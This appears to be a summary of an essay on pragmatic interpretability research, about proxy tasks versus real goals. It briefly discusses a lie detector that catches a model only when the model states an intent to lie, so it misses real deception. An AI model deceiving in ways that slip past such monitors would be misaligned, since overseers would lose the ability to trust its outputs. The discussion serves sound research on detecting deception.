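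A team that ties its research to a goal can keep improving on a proxy without getting closer to the goal. The post gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes that it ought to lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases but miss real deception.

A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have planned the most important discoveries this way, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. The post leaves room for curiosity, but suggests setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task to check the result on. It also reports that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds such tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research.

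For toxic text, a practical goal might be to keep a customer service chatbot from insulting people who are angry with it. Whether a model chooses "idiot" or "artist" is a weak proxy for this goal, because a chatbot can be insulting without using either word. A better proxy would be to predict which new conversations will end in an insult, and to compare the predictions with those of someone who has only read the transcripts. The researcher could still use the two-word task to find the components, then use the new conversations to test whether those components matter beyond the two words.
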